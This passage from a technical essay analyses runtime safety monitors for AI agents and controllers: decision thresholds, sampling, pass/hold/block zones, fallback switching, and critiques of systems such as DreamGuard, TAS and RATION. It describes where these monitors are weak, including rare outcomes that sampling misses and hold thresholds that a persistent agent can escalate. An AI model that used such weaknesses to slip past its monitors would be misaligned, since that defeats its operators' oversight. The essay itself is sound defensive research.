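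Keeping the promise also causes more needless switches. If the true risk is only 0.5%, the monitor that requires 119 clean samples switches 45% of the time, compared with 18% for the one that requires 39. Each switch has an expected loss of 1.25, compared with 0.25 for continuing. The extra switches are easier to justify when the people who could be harmed have no reason to accept the developer's prior. A conformal margin would not be enough to keep this promise, because its coverage is an average over states.

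### One error in many runs

A monitor with a stored risk table may use the same estimate in thousands of runs. If 10,000 runs each have a known risk of 2%, about 200 will end in harm, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 30. If every run instead has the same unknown risk, equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the total will be either zero or about 400. The average is still 200, but the total is much harder to predict because the runs share the same unknown risk.

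The spread matters here if losses grow faster than the number of harmful runs. Suppose the operator can compensate up to 300 users but would go bankrupt above that. Bankruptcy is practically impossible with a known risk of 2%, but its probability is about 50% with the uncertain risk. The operator should therefore accept a somewhat higher average risk to avoid the uncertainty. Catastrophic harm in a single run does not have this effect by itself, because its full cost is already in C_h.

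Better evidence is also worth more when many decisions use it, because the operator pays for the extra data only once. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca* estimates the effect of uncertainty about a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer. At the threshold where uncertainty matters most, it could mean missing three net correct diagnoses a year in a population with 1,000 decisions, or 30 in one with 10,000.

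### When another sample is worth its cost

More evidence helps a monitor only if it could change the decision. Let L_s be the expected loss from switching. The current best choice has an expected loss of min(C_h E[r], L_s). After new data D, the monitor can choose again, so the value of the data is

V = min(C_h E[r], L_s) − E[min(C_h E[r | D], L_s)]

Sampling is worthwhile if V is greater than its cost, including the cost of delay.

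In the example with the uniform prior, one more sample has no value because the monitor switches whatever the result. A clean sample lowers the average risk only from 5.6% to 5.3%, and a violation raises it. But several more samples could change the decision. The table shows plans that stop sampling at the first violation and let the agent continue only if every sample is clean. Savings and prices use the same scale as the costs above, on which switching costs 1.25.

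| Maximum extra samples | Chance that all are clean | Average samples drawn | Expected saving | Highest worthwhile price per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 | 43% | 15 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 44 | 28% | 22 | 0.124 | 0.006 |
| 103 | 14% | 34 | 0.119 | 0.004 |

Stopping after 44 extra samples saves slightly more than continuing to the 103 needed to reach the 95% bound. The longer plan uses more samples and sends more safe states to the fallback. If the same answer applied to 1,000 runs, the 44-sample plan would save about 124 instead of 0.124, and samples would be worthwhile at almost a thousand times the price.

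With the ten-observation prior, the next sample does have value, worth 0.003, because it has a 0.4% chance of containing a violation. A violation would raise the average risk to 4.1% and make the monitor switch.

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) analyse this choice for programs that simulate possible actions. They call a rule that considers only the next sample "myopic". They prove that whenever the myopic rule takes a sample, the optimal rule does too, so the myopic rule can err only by stopping too early, as it does in the example with the uniform prior.

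They also prove two limits on how much to sample. The average number of extra samples should not exceed the value of knowing the exact risk divided by the price of a sample. Here, knowing the risk would save 0.23, so at a price of 0.01 the average should be no more than 23. The second limit is a maximum for any run that starts from a uniform prior:

n ≤ λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

Here λ is the value of the known option on a scale from 0 (harm) to 1 (no loss), and c is the value lost by taking one sample, on the same scale. For switching, λ is 0.975. A loss of 0.01 per sample converts to c = 0.0002, which gives an upper limit of 118 samples, including the first 16. This is only a limit, and none of the plans in the table is worthwhile at that loss per sample.

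*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) describes the general choice as either stopping now or doing one more computation and then continuing optimally, where computation is either limited by a budget or penalized. Its equations define the ideal policy, but a program may not be able to solve them efficiently. A developer can get a useful approximation by comparing a few fixed plans in advance, as in the table.

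### Three zones from costs

Doctors use a similar calculation to decide whether to order a test. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a final test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds from this idea. A doctor neither tests nor treats if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and tests if it is in between.

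A monitor can use the same method. Suppose a slower check costs 0.15, catches 90% of runs that would end in harm, and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the average risk is p and the monitor switches after a flag, the expected losses are

Continue: 50p

Check: 0.15 + 1.25(0.1 + 0.8p) + 50(0.1p) = 0.275 + 6p

Switch: 1.25

Continuing has the lowest expected loss when the average risk is below 0.6%, checking when it is between 0.6% and 16%, and switching when it is above 16%. The monitor with the ten-observation prior should continue at 0.4%, while the one with the uniform prior should run the check at 5.6%. The choice depends only on the average risk and the losses involved. The middle range widens if the check becomes more accurate or running it causes less loss, and it can disappear if running the check causes a large loss.

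### Three zones from confidence bounds

A developer who has promised a limit can build the zones from confidence bounds instead:

1. Continue if the upper bound on the risk is below the threshold.
2. Switch if the lower bound is above the threshold.
3. Otherwise, hold the action and gather evidence within a fixed budget of samples and time.
4. If the budget runs out, take a default action that depends on whether the harm would be reversible.

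With 16 samples and a 2.5% threshold, three violations are enough for the monitor to switch. Two violations put the lower 95% bound at 2.3%, just below the threshold, so the monitor holds the action and gathers more evidence. It does the same after 16 clean samples because the upper bound is still 17%, which means 16 samples are never enough to let the agent continue.

If the monitor checks the bounds after every sample, it needs a sequential test. Even then, it will often exhaust its budget on states whose risk is close to the threshold.

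The time budget must end while the fallback can still work. In the earlier example, the monitor had ten minutes to reverse the rename. If each continuation takes a minute and 20 can run at once, another 103 samples take six minutes, which leaves enough time. A monitor for a car two seconds from the edge of its recoverable region can't wait that long.

When the budget runs out, the monitor must decide, and the argument about average risk applies again. The threshold also depends on whether the harm can be reversed. If a backup reduces the loss from 50 to 5, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 20.5%, and the agent may continue even at the pessimistic risk estimate of 5.6%. Without a backup, the monitor should switch. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* describes a similar distinction in medicine. Regulators can approve a promising treatment while research continues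 if they can later reverse the approval, but waiting may be better if reversal is costly.

Evidence from the middle zone can also improve the monitor. Cairoli and colleagues describe a rule that rejects a neural network's safety prediction when measures of its uncertainty suggest an error. Developers can then collect new training data from the rejected states, where more data would help the network most.

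### DreamGuard's pass, hold and block decisions

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents with three verdicts. A small neural network keeps a running summary of the agent's trajectory and predicts the state that would follow the proposed action. From this prediction it calculates one score for immediate danger and another for signs that the run is moving towards danger. The monitor combines the immediate score with averages of recent values of the second score, so that weak warnings can add up.

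DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate score reaches one threshold, holds it if the combined score reaches another, and otherwise lets it pass. Both thresholds come from the highest scores in safe calibration runs, and the blocking threshold has a stricter false alarm limit. If there are too few calibration runs for the chosen limit, DreamGuard uses the highest available score instead of an infinite threshold, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds.

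The team trained and calibrated the monitor on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs with a hold or block | Safe runs with a hold or block |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

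The false alarm rate rose on every new benchmark, and on AgentDojo it was almost eight times the original rate. The low rate on SafetyDrift is also uncertain. All the published rates for that benchmark match counts out of 27, and one false alarm in 27 safe runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. DreamGuard intervened before the first dangerous action in 96.3% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs, but in only 34.8% of unsafe ASSE-Security runs, where danger is usually more immediate.

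In a live test, a GPT-5.1 agent handled 9 of 48 unsafe cases safely without a guardrail and 35 with DreamGuard, only three more than with the best competing guardrail. It completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks with either guardrail and 49 without one. In the benchmark tests, DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per decision on average.

These results show that a fast monitor can prevent harm without stopping most useful work, but not that a separate "hold" verdict helps. The scoring counts holds and blocks together, and in the published algorithm either one ends the monitored run. A hold also depends on how high the combined score is, not on an error margin around it. To test the value of a middle zone, a developer would have to use the hold to gather evidence and measure how often that evidence improved the final decision.

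### Limiting the worst outcomes

An average can also hide how much the possible outcomes differ in severity. Suppose one action always causes a loss of 1, and another causes no loss 99% of the time and a loss of 60 the other 1%. The second has the lower average loss, 0.6, but the average loss across its worst 5% of outcomes is 12. An operator who can't tolerate a loss of 60 may prefer the first action.

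In November 2026, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, applied this idea to agents. Their system, TAS, works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a safety budget of 20 for the whole task.
2. For each proposed action, TAS samples 200 possible outputs and scores the cost of each with fixed rules and a language model.
3. It calculates a weighted average of roughly the most costly 5%.
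4. If this value is within the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and its actual cost comes out of the budget.
5. Otherwise, TAS restores the previous state and asks for a different action. After several failed attempts, such as three, it ends the task with a fixed safe response.

By the rules alone, a low-risk read takes 0.4 from the budget, while a critical, irreversible action takes at least 26.4, more than the whole budget. The table shows attack success rates in one benchmark, averaged over four language models. Direct attacks put instructions in the user's prompt, and indirect ones put them in material that the agent reads.

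| Version | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Full TAS | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| Average cost instead of the worst outcomes | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| Equal weights for the worst outcomes | 62.5% | 38.7% |
| One sample instead of 200 | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| No shared budget | 85.5% | 55.0% |

TAS clearly reduced successful attacks, but this comparison is weak evidence that its use of tail risk was the reason. The average cost is never higher than the average of the worst outcomes, so a monitor with the same budget of 20 will interrupt less often if it uses the average. A fair test would lower the budget for the version that uses the average until both versions interrupted the same share of harmless tasks. The result for equal weights is also puzzling, because with the published settings the largest weight is only about 5% greater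 than the smallest, which seems too little to explain a 17-point difference.

Sampling limits what TAS can detect. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among 200 samples. If it doesn't appear, TAS can't detect it, however the samples are weighted. Sampling also adds to the computation, which totals 2.34 times that of an undefended agent.

### Switching back

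After a switch, the monitor must determine when to return control to the original controller. If it uses the same threshold in both directions, noise in the risk estimate can make it switch back and forth. Suppose the true risk stays at the threshold of 2.5%, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Half of all estimates will be above the threshold, so the monitor will change controllers at about half of its checks.

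The monitor can avoid this by using a lower threshold for returning, a minimum waiting time, or both. In the table, it always switches to the fallback when the estimate is above 2.5%.

| Condition for returning | Switches per 100 checks | Time under the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate below 2.5% | 50 | 50% |
| Below 2.5%, after at least 20 checks | 9 | 91% |
| Below 1.5% | 4 | 96% |
| Below 1.5%, after at least 20 checks | 3 | 97% |

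The fallback stays in control much longer, but mainly while the risk remains close to the threshold. If the risk falls to 1%, 84% of estimates will be below 1.5%, and the controller can resume control soon after any waiting time ends.

A monitor that retests repeatedly also has to combine the results. Suppose it draws 16 new samples at each attempt to return and accepts if none of them is a violation. A state with a 10% chance of violation per sample passes a single attempt 19% of the time, but it passes at least one of ten attempts 87% of the time. The monitor should therefore keep earlier violations in its estimate unless something relevant has changed.

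### Reverse switching in the Neural Simplex Architecture

In the original Simplex design, once the fallback takes over, the capable controller stays off until a person turns it back on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds automatic return and retrains the capable controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in charge. The network keeps proposing actions, and a simulator calculates what each one would do. The training penalises proposals that would have led outside the recoverable region.

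Returning control to the neural controller requires more than the absence of a reason to switch away from it. One version of the return condition simulates the neural controller for several steps and returns control only if no switch would occur. The other requires a minimum distance from the switching boundary. The choice of condition does not affect the safety guarantee, because the monitor still checks every action after control returns.

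Phan and colleagues tested the distance version on a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next action would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. The neural controller resumes only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which rules out another switch for the next four steps.

The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. The team then tested the controller alone, before and after retraining, from the same 1,000 starting positions.

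| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an action that would trigger a switch | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

The second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback turns the pump off, because nothing in the system can remove excess insulin. The neural controller regains control of the pump if a simulation of the next ten time steps shows no need to switch to the fallback. The team deliberately undertrained the controller, and the fallback had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the remaining 9,600.

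The experiments show that retraining during a fallback can prevent repeated failures, at least in simulations with an accurate model. They did not compare the stricter return condition with a single threshold, so they don't show how much the stricter condition helped. A monitor that relies on risk estimates would need new estimates for the retrained controller before returning control to it.

A minimum waiting time can be long. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) calculated one for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths and recorded how long it took to bring the robot back. The longest time for any state in the region they used was 12.45 seconds, so the fallback always keeps control for at least that long.

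On a track with sharp corners, a fully trained neural controller averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed up to 1.38 m from the path. The Simplex switch kept the robot safe, with a largest deviation of 0.71 m, but the average speed fell to 0.49 m/s, the same as with the fallback alone. On a gentler track, the switch left the speed almost unchanged. Jäger and colleagues attribute the loss of performance to cautious estimates of the safe region and the waiting time.

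### When caution makes a monitor unusable

A wide middle zone can make a monitor so disruptive that people turn it off. One F-16 pilot predicted that false rescues would have this effect. With only 16 samples per action, the rule based on confidence bounds would hold every action. In one comparison of seven configurations, TAS had the lowest false alarm rate but still wrongly flagged 37% of harmless cases.

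Holding more actions doesn't help if the monitor holds the wrong ones. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that could withhold an agent's answer. With three open models, it withheld answers on 13% to 55% of tasks, but the withheld answers were no more likely to be wrong than answers chosen at random. With one model, the answers the monitor let through were correct 29.9% of the time, compared with 44.7% without the monitor. Developers should compare any middle zone with a baseline that holds the same share of actions at random.

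The objection is strongest against a monitor that treats every action alike. If only 4 of an agent's 200 actions are irreversible, requiring high confidence for those 4 actions causes at most 4 holds. For the other 196, the monitor can use the average risk and rely on undoing mistakes. Labelled runs from similar states can also narrow the zone, because they provide a better prior than the uniform one.

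A hold can also be less disruptive than a halt. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tracks how many tool calls an agent makes, how many of those calls change something, and how much text the agent processes. It sets a threshold for each at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs of similar tasks. If an action would exceed a threshold, the monitor holds the action and asks the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold to 1.5 times its previous value. Separate rules, such as a list of permitted recipients, still block violations outright. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the full system reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% without reducing the share of tasks completed.

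With three thresholds at the 95th percentile, between 5% and 15% of similar harmless runs would trigger at least one hold. Raising a threshold after each hold prevents constant interruptions, but it also lets a persistent agent do more before the next hold. After four holds, a limit of 10 calls has become 50, without any evidence that the agent is safer. A developer could avoid this by raising the threshold only after a check finds the activity harmless, and by keeping a fixed limit for irreversible actions.
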